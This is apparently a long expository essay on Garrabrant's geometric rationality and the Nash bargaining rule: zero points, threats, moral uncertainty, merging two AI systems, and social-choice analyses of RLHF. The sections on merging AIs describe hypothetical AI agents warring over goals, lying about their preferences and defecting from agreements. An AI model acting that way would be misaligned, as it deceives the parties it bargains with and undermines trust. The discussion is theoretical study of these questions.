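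Epstein and Segal had made the same reply thirty years earlier to the complaint that anyone who favours Diamond's coin should ignore each result and toss again for ever. In one example, two people toss a fair coin for a unit of health worth 10 and agree to take one unit of money each, worth 2. The winner would then have 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. If the group applied the product rule to these outcomes alone after the toss, it would break the agreement and give both units of money to the loser, for whom they are worth 3 together, because 10 × 3 is 30. The group keeps the agreement if it first adds to each person's utility what they would have had under the agreement if the coin had landed the other way. Keeping the agreement then scores 14 × 14 = 196, and breaking it scores 12 × 15 = 180.

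A commenter asked what "prefer" means if the couple prefer Boston to Atlanta and yet refuse to switch. Garrabrant answered that they prefer Boston when the choice is only between those two cities, but prefer a different plan when the choice also includes California. He thinks the usual argument for utility functions assumes that preferences must change in response to new information, and that a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging refutes this. Someone tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he pays you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. If you decided before the toss, you would want to be a person who pays, which means paying even after the coin has landed tails.

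The reply answers the Dutch book argument, since a couple who stick to their policy lose no money. But it gives no reason to violate independence, because an agent that adds utilities can also be updateless, and so can one with no interest in fairness. The reason has to come from the intuition that Alice is owed something because Bob was likely to get California.

### Three ways to deny the violation

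One commenter argued that the violation disappears if we describe the outcomes more finely. "Atlanta after losing the California job" is a different outcome from "Atlanta when there never was a job", and the couple can assign it a higher utility. An ordinary utility function then represents all their choices. This works formally, but if Alice and Bob each care only about where they live, it keeps the independence axiom by giving up the third of Harsanyi's conditions, that the group respect unanimity. Both are indifferent between the two versions of Atlanta, and between the two versions of Boston. A group that respects unanimity must be indifferent too, so it can't reverse its ranking of the cities. This conflict doesn't arise if Alice and Bob themselves mind about broken promises or lost chances, as another commenter assumed when he described Bob's options as "Atlanta" and "Boston and upset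 Alice". The two versions of Atlanta are then different outcomes for them, and their own utilities should reflect that.

Others thought that the couple had overlooked a better deal. If they move to Boston, Bob gains 3 units and Alice loses 1. If Bob could transfer 1.5 units of utility to Alice one for one, both would have 2.5 in Boston, which is better for each of them than Atlanta. Garrabrant accepted that a couple who can make transfers at a fixed rate should maximise the sum at that rate and then make the transfer. He had chosen a big decision so that no transfer would make up for it. The geometric rule also recommends Boston when such transfers are possible, because a larger total leaves more for both. The objection therefore limits where the example applies, but doesn't count against the rule. Many real decisions do allow compensation, though the loss of a kidney or a preferred place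 to live is hard to compensate for.

A third commenter objected to calling the couple's rule a preference. He said that a group may have good reasons to use an inefficient procedure, such as making it pointless for members to lie, but that we should call it a mechanism or a decision rule, not an alternative theory of rationality. Harsanyi had shown that only the weighted sum gives a group something that behaves like a preference. Garrabrant asked why Bob could have preferences but the couple could not. He thinks a single person may reasonably treat her own conflicting desires the way Alice and Bob treat each other.

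Much of this last disagreement is about what it means to have preferences. If it means satisfying the VNM axioms, groups that multiply utilities have none, but it doesn't follow that they should stop multiplying. The commenter also needs to argue that a group should be consistent in the way an individual is, and Diamond's example makes that harder to argue because the coin flip doesn't look like a confusion.

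### When multiplying makes everyone worse off

A more serious objection comes from the literature on prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The ex-ante version applies a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's expected well-being, then adds up the results. The logarithm is such a function, and adding the logarithms of utilities ranks options the same way as multiplying the utilities. If we read utility as well-being, the geometric rule with equal weights is therefore a form of ex-ante prioritarianism.

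Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, shows that every version of this theory can lead to a series of choices that lowers everyone's expected utility. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two choices a group will face. On heads, the group can give Alice and Bob 1 each, or give Alice 1.6 and Bob 0.5. On tails, it can give them 1 each, or give Alice 0.5 and Bob 1.6. The product rule picks 1 each in either case, since 1.6 × 0.5 is only 0.8. But always taking the unequal option would give Alice and Bob each an expected utility of 1.05. A group that adds utilities does take it, because 2.1 is more than 2, and it doesn't have to remember anything about the coin.

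The objection applies to the geometric rule if the group reapplies the rule after the coin lands. It doesn't apply to an updateless group, because such a group judges whole plans as they stood before the toss, and the plan that gives each person 1.05 has the highest product. Gustafsson considers this reply under the name "resolute choice" and finds two faults with it.

First, the starting point seems arbitrary, because the decision tree could always start earlier. Starting from each agent's first choice doesn't help. If Alice decides when a coin lands heads and Bob decides when it lands tails, and neither has made a choice before, both pick the option that gives them 1 each, and both lose. Starting from the beginning of time would cover everyone, but it's doubtful that people who might never have existed had any expectation of well-being then.

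The same problem arises for Alice and Bob. Garrabrant extends his reply to a couple who never discussed a fallback before the job fell through, and who now follow the policy they would have chosen if they had. That policy depends on when they imagine choosing it. They go to Atlanta if they imagine choosing a week ago, when California was 80% likely, but to Boston if they imagine choosing a year ago, when it was perhaps 10% likely. The natural starting point for an actual agreement is the day the couple made it, but Garrabrant has no rule for choosing the starting point of a hypothetical one.

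Gustafsson's other complaint is that a resolute group stops favouring the worse off. After heads, it takes half a unit from Bob so that Alice, who would otherwise be his equal, can have 1.6. It does this even though it knows the coin has landed and Bob can no longer win. That is awkward for a prioritarian, but less so for Garrabrant, who wants the policy as a whole to be fair and never claimed it would protect whoever turns out to be unlucky. It should still trouble readers who liked the product because it favours the person with least.

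### The Pareto frontier

The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Two agents about to merge into one that will act for both should want a Pareto optimal merger. The pairs of expected utilities they could reach, lotteries included, form a convex region, because a lottery lies on the straight line between its outcomes. Through any point on the region's outer edge, the Pareto frontier, one can draw a straight line with the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which that point has the highest weighted sum of utilities. An agent that adds utilities can therefore carry out any Pareto optimal bargain the two agents strike.

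Alice and Bob could strike their bargain in this way, because their plan of California with Atlanta as the fallback maximises any sum that counts Alice's units between three and nine times as heavily as Bob's. If her units count five times as heavily, California scores 15, Atlanta 11 and Boston 9. An agent with these preferences goes to California if it can and otherwise to Atlanta, and it can turn down the penny trade without remembering lost possibilities.

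The same agent would also choose Atlanta if California had never come up, whereas Alice and Bob would then prefer Boston. A group that adds utilities strictly prefers Boston only if it counts Alice's units less than three times as heavily as Bob's, and prefers Atlanta as the fallback only if it counts them more than three times as heavily. So we can't tell from one choice of policy whether a group multiplies or adds. We have to compare what it would do with different options available. A group that multiplies adjusts its coefficients to the options, while Harsanyi's group keeps them fixed.

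If the agents can foresee every decision they'll face, they could use the geometric rule once to choose the coefficients on their utilities, then maximize the weighted sum from then on. The remaining dispute would mainly concern places where the frontier is straight. There the sum is the same for a range of options, as when Ann and someone else have equal claims to one hat. The merged agent may toss a coin to decide who gets it, but it doesn't prefer the toss to simply choosing one of them. If the hat became even 1% more valuable to Ann, the merged agent would give it to her for certain, while the geometric rule would still give her a 50% chance.

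The argument has less force for decisions that neither party foresaw when they agreed, because the merged agent will apply its fixed coefficients to those too, and one party may lose every time. The parties also have to trust the merged agent, which the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks they often wouldn't. Multiplying the utilities again for each new set of options leaves both parties with something, but it can also produce the losses in Gustafsson's example, where both would have done better by taking turns winning.

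## Zero points, weights and use in AI systems

Before a group can multiply its members' utilities, someone has to set each person's zero point and decide how much each person counts. Both choices can affect how the geometric rule ranks the options, but the units used for each person's utility don't.

When Ann and Ben choose between the climb, the festival and the lake, with home as zero for both, the rule picks the lake, which gives Ann 4 and Ben 0.6. A friend might then offer to spend the day with Ben, which would be worth 0.5 to him. If that becomes his zero, he gains only 0.1 from the lake and 0.5 from the festival, and the rule switches to a lottery with a 62.5% chance of the lake and a 37.5% chance of the festival. On the original scale, Ann's expected utility falls from 4 to 2.5 and Ben's rises from 0.6 to 0.75, although he never sees his friend and nobody's preferences have changed.

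This is a reasonable prediction about two people who can walk away. Ben has less to lose if the talks fail, so he can hold out for more. It is less attractive as an account of fairness, because it gives more to whoever was already better placed.

### Threats and boundaries

Ben can get the same result without a friend. Suppose he threatens to practise the drums under Ann's window all day if they can't agree. This would leave her 6 units worse off than a quiet day at home, and him 0.1 worse off. If we measure both people's gains from the day of drumming, the rule again picks the lake with probability 62.5% and the festival otherwise. The threat helps Ben because every outing now counts as a large gain for Ann, so a further unit for her raises the product by a smaller proportion. Ann has the same incentive to threaten Ben. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* raises the question of what happens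 when agents threaten or fight each other, but leaves it open.

Garrabrant hoped that understanding "boundaries" might supply the zero points. A boundary roughly separates a person's own business from what is open to negotiation. If Ann's peace and quiet lies inside her boundary, Ben can't use his drumming to set the zero point, and they end up at the lake again.

But people disagree about boundaries. Suppose a factory owner wants to release smoke over a village. If she may do so by default, the zero point includes the smoke, and the villagers have to pay her to stop. If the villagers are entitled to clean air by default, she has to pay them for permission. The geometric rule divides the gains in either case, but the choice of zero point determines who pays whom. Adopting a theory of boundaries that settles such cases would therefore mean making much of the moral judgment before applying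 the rule.

When he ended the series, Garrabrant wrote that he didn't have the mathematics for a complete framework, and that many of the posts had been "propagandizing, and not drawing attention to the flaws". The flaw he named was the question of where the zero points come from. He had been putting off the series until he had a better theoretical basis, but published what he had because people in his community wanted orientation after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. He described the result as a reaction to a flawed theory and an indication of where a better one might be found.

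### When nobody can walk away

The zero point is even harder to find when the parties are not people. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) apply the Nash solution to someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. The theories take the place of the bargainers, and each is weighted by her confidence in it. Since theories don't negotiate, there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Candidates for the zero point include the worst available result according to each theory, the result of following a theory picked at random, and the result of doing nothing.

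In one of their examples, Abdullah runs a grant programme and is torn between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. One of his four applicants proposes to study migraine by injecting rats with an enormous number of randomly chosen chemicals. The table gives the value of each grant under both theories. The last two columns give the product of each grant's gains under the two theories, assuming he has equal confidence in them and sets each theory's zero at its worst option. The first of these columns leaves out the rat study, and the second includes it.

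| Grant | All animals | Humans only | Product without rat study | Product with rat study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Adding the rat study to Abdullah's options changes his choice from the disease project to the cash transfers, even though the rat study is worse than the disease project under both theories. The addition lowers one theory's zero to −50, which has the same effect as Ben's drums. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a reason to set the zero using only Pareto optimal options.

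A badly placed zero can also make someone's choice follow a theory she barely believes. Suppose she has 99% confidence in one theory and 1% in another, and they disagree about two options. Suppose also that, for the unlikely theory, the zero is exactly as good as its less favoured option. Under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, she still chooses the unlikely theory's preferred option if, for the likely theory, the zero is more than 99 times as far below the worse option as that option is below the better one. They consider the Nash rule somewhat more resistant to this kind of fanaticism than adding, but not immune.

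### Counting people and grouping decisions

Setting the weights requires deciding who counts as one party. Splitting a theory or a person into two identical copies makes no difference if the copies share the original weight, because x^0.2 × x^0.3 = x^0.5. But if every person gets an equal weight, a person gains by being copied. Suppose Ann and Ben both want a hat and each has an even chance of getting it. If Ben became two people who both wanted the original Ben to have the hat, his chance would rise to two-thirds.

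*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* shows a further problem: bargaining between two groups generally gives a different result from bargaining among all their members. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl can earn 12 units together and divide them freely. Each would earn nothing alone, but Ann and Ben could earn 2 each without Carl. If the three bargain as individuals, each gets 4. If Ann and Ben bargain as a pair, their joint score is the product of their utilities, a × b, and their zero point is 4, the score they could reach without Carl. The rule then maximises (ab − 4) × c, which gives Ann and Ben about 4.3 each and Carl about 3.4. If the pair's zero point were 0 instead, and the pair had the weight of one person, Ann and Ben would get 3 each and Carl 6.

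The post avoids part of this difficulty by assuming that if anyone refuses a deal, everyone acts alone, though real groups often split into factions. The post's author thinks the result would disappoint Garrabrant, who wanted a rule that works the same way at every scale.

Decisions also have to be grouped. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving $1 million to homeless people and spending it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is equally confident in total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours the extinction work. Commonsense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

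If Jenny takes the decisions one at a time, the Nash rule has her toss a fair coin for each. With the numbers in the example, this is worth 0 on average under either theory. If she considers the decisions together, the rule has her let the two die and fund the extinction work, which is worth 9 under both. Adding the values leads to that same choice whether she takes the decisions separately or together. The Nash rule's dependence on how decisions are grouped is a serious problem, because nobody can consider all of life's decisions at once and there is no obvious place to divide them.

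Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that adding the theories' values is better, once they are on a common scale. They also doubt that the Nash rule captures why people like to compromise. Someone torn between two charities may want to split her donation. But if the value of a donation is proportional to its size, a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one charity is just as good under the rule.

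### Merging two AI systems

The question of how to combine goals also arises for artificial agents. In the mailing list message *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Wei Dai (2008) describes one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a destructive war.

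The two AIs might avoid the war by merging into a new AI that maximises the sum of their utilities. If the new AI had a 95% chance of success with paperclips and a 90% chance with staples, it would always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. If it instead maximised the product of their expected utilities, with failure counted as zero, it would choose by a fair coin toss, giving the paperclip AI a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI a 45% chance. Dai concluded that standard decision theory was inadequate for agents that represent groups.

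When Dai repeated the example under one of Garrabrant's posts, a reader replied that the AIs could first toss a trusted coin and then build an AI with only the winner's goal. That AI would satisfy the VNM axioms, as expected from the argument about the Pareto frontier. Another reader raised the zero-point problem again by asking why each side should expect about half when one might be more likely to win a war. Suppose the paperclip AI would win a war 60% of the time and the staple AI 20% of the time, and a merged AI were sure to succeed at whichever goal it chose. The Nash solution would then give paperclips a 70% probability. Because this probability depends on each side's chance of winning a war, both AIs would have a reason to arm themselves before negotiating.

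Dai's other example involves a difference in beliefs. Two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 units to each. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which they could otherwise spend on something worth 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying either, and so try neither. Multiplying utilities doesn't help if the merged AI still averages the beliefs.

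Richard Ngo, who had left OpenAI to work independently, proposed a broader theory called coalitional agency in March 2025. It describes an agent as a group of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, and it should apply to people, companies and countries as well. Ngo draws on Garrabrant's argument that rational agents may lock in fairness through prior agreements, but his main objection to summing utilities is that agents may not be able to trust each other. If two agents toss a coin to decide whose goal to follow, the loser has a strong incentive to break the deal. Agents also usually have to ask each other what they want, and they can lie when they answer.

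Ngo therefore thinks agents should look for incentive-compatible procedures, in which each agent does best by following the rules honestly. His model is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. Agents can't foresee every decision they'll face, so he suggests they bargain over procedures, such as voting or giving each agent its own area of responsibility. He thinks the Nash solution should still apply to that bargain in principle. He calls the work vague and tentative, and admits that incentive-compatible procedures are hard to design.

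The geometric rule is not incentive-compatible either. If Ben says the lake is worth 0.4 to him when it is really worth 0.6, the rule gives the festival a one-in-six chance and the lake the rest. Ben's true expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.67, and Ann's falls from 4 to 3.3. Ben gains by misstating how his utilities compare with each other, but he would gain nothing by exaggerating them all by the same factor.

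Ngo argued that an agent that adds utilities would give all the cake to one side or not care who gets it. A commenter replied that agents who value every cake equally should welcome always giving the cakes to whichever of them is cheaper to supply. Each might get nothing half the time but slightly more than twice as much the rest of the time. Ngo accepted this for ideal conditions, but said it would tempt each agent to lie about costs, and to defect once it learned it would get no more cake. Another commenter saw no need to build an agent out of parts, since a single agent can choose to consult others and act as their coalition would want.

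### Training on many people's feedback

Developers of language models already combine the preferences of many people. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how RLHF combines people's preferences. In the idealised case of unlimited data, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable.

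Borda scores also depend on how many near-duplicate answers are included. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so A ranks higher. Now add a paraphrase of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. A is preferred to each of the other answers by 60% of people, so its average is 60%. B is preferred to A by only 40%, but everyone prefers it to its paraphrase, so its average is 70% and it now ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though someone still has to define which answers are similar.

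*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a reward model of limited complexity can score one answer below another even when everybody prefers it. The model has to fit all the comparisons with one formula, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong. Harsanyi's and Nash's conditions both rule this out.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make the choice of rule explicit. They measure each person's welfare against a model that picks at random between two answers. This baseline could serve as a zero point for the geometric rule, but they cite Harsanyi and maximise a weighted sum, so the baseline doesn't affect which model is best. They also study the incentive problem that worries Ngo. Under their assumptions, a single model can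 have the same expected effects as picking a participant at random and following that person's preferences, a procedure in which nobody gains by lying.

### Two uses of Nash's name

Nash learning from human feedback uses the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. It has little to do with the Nash bargaining solution. Two versions of a language model compete to produce the answer that people would prefer, so one version's success counts against the other. Training moves towards a version that no rival beats more than half the time. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends this contest to more than two models.

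Nash learning and maximising the product of everyone's utilities can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose 70% of people want answer A, 30% want answer B, and each person gets zero utility from the answer they don't want. Nash learning always gives A, because a majority prefers A to B, while maximising the product gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The welfare justification for Nash learning concerns average utility. Halpern and colleagues report that if each person supplies only one comparison, no method has a better worst-case guarantee for average utility.

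Economists call the product of utilities Nash welfare. Training a model to maximise it requires more information than RLHF usually collects. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the product favours the first answer. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough.

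Some recent work uses the product anyway, with different parties and zero points. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) is the closest to Garrabrant's setting. Its algorithm learns from several users' choices between pairs of options and tries to maximize the product of their utilities, which the paper assumes are positive. *GTAlign* (2025) trains a language model on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's own, so the bargain is between the user and the assistant. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) treats fairness between groups of people as a bargaining problem and uses the performance of an existing predictor as the zero point, which has the advantage of being measurable.

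*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) combines Nash's equilibrium with his bargaining solution. Several training objectives first compete until they reach an equilibrium, which becomes the zero point, and the method then searches for the largest product of gains over it. Because two losses multiply to a positive number, the method replaces each gain with a function that stays positive and barely changes gains that are safely above zero. The paper takes the product from economics, not from Garrabrant.

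The geometric rule can also emerge without anyone choosing it. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies what happens when developers repeatedly retrain a model on its own outputs, keeping only those that users select. In a simulation, users' preferences had two peaks, and the weight q set the influence of one of them. The Nash solution predicts that a share q of the outputs will end up near that peak, just as it divides $100 in proportion to the weights when the zero point is getting nothing. The distances tested between the peaks were 1, 2, 3 and 5. The error shrank rapidly as the distance grew, and at 5 the shares matched the prediction exactly. However, the users were artificial, and the formula fits less well when tastes overlap, as real people's often do.
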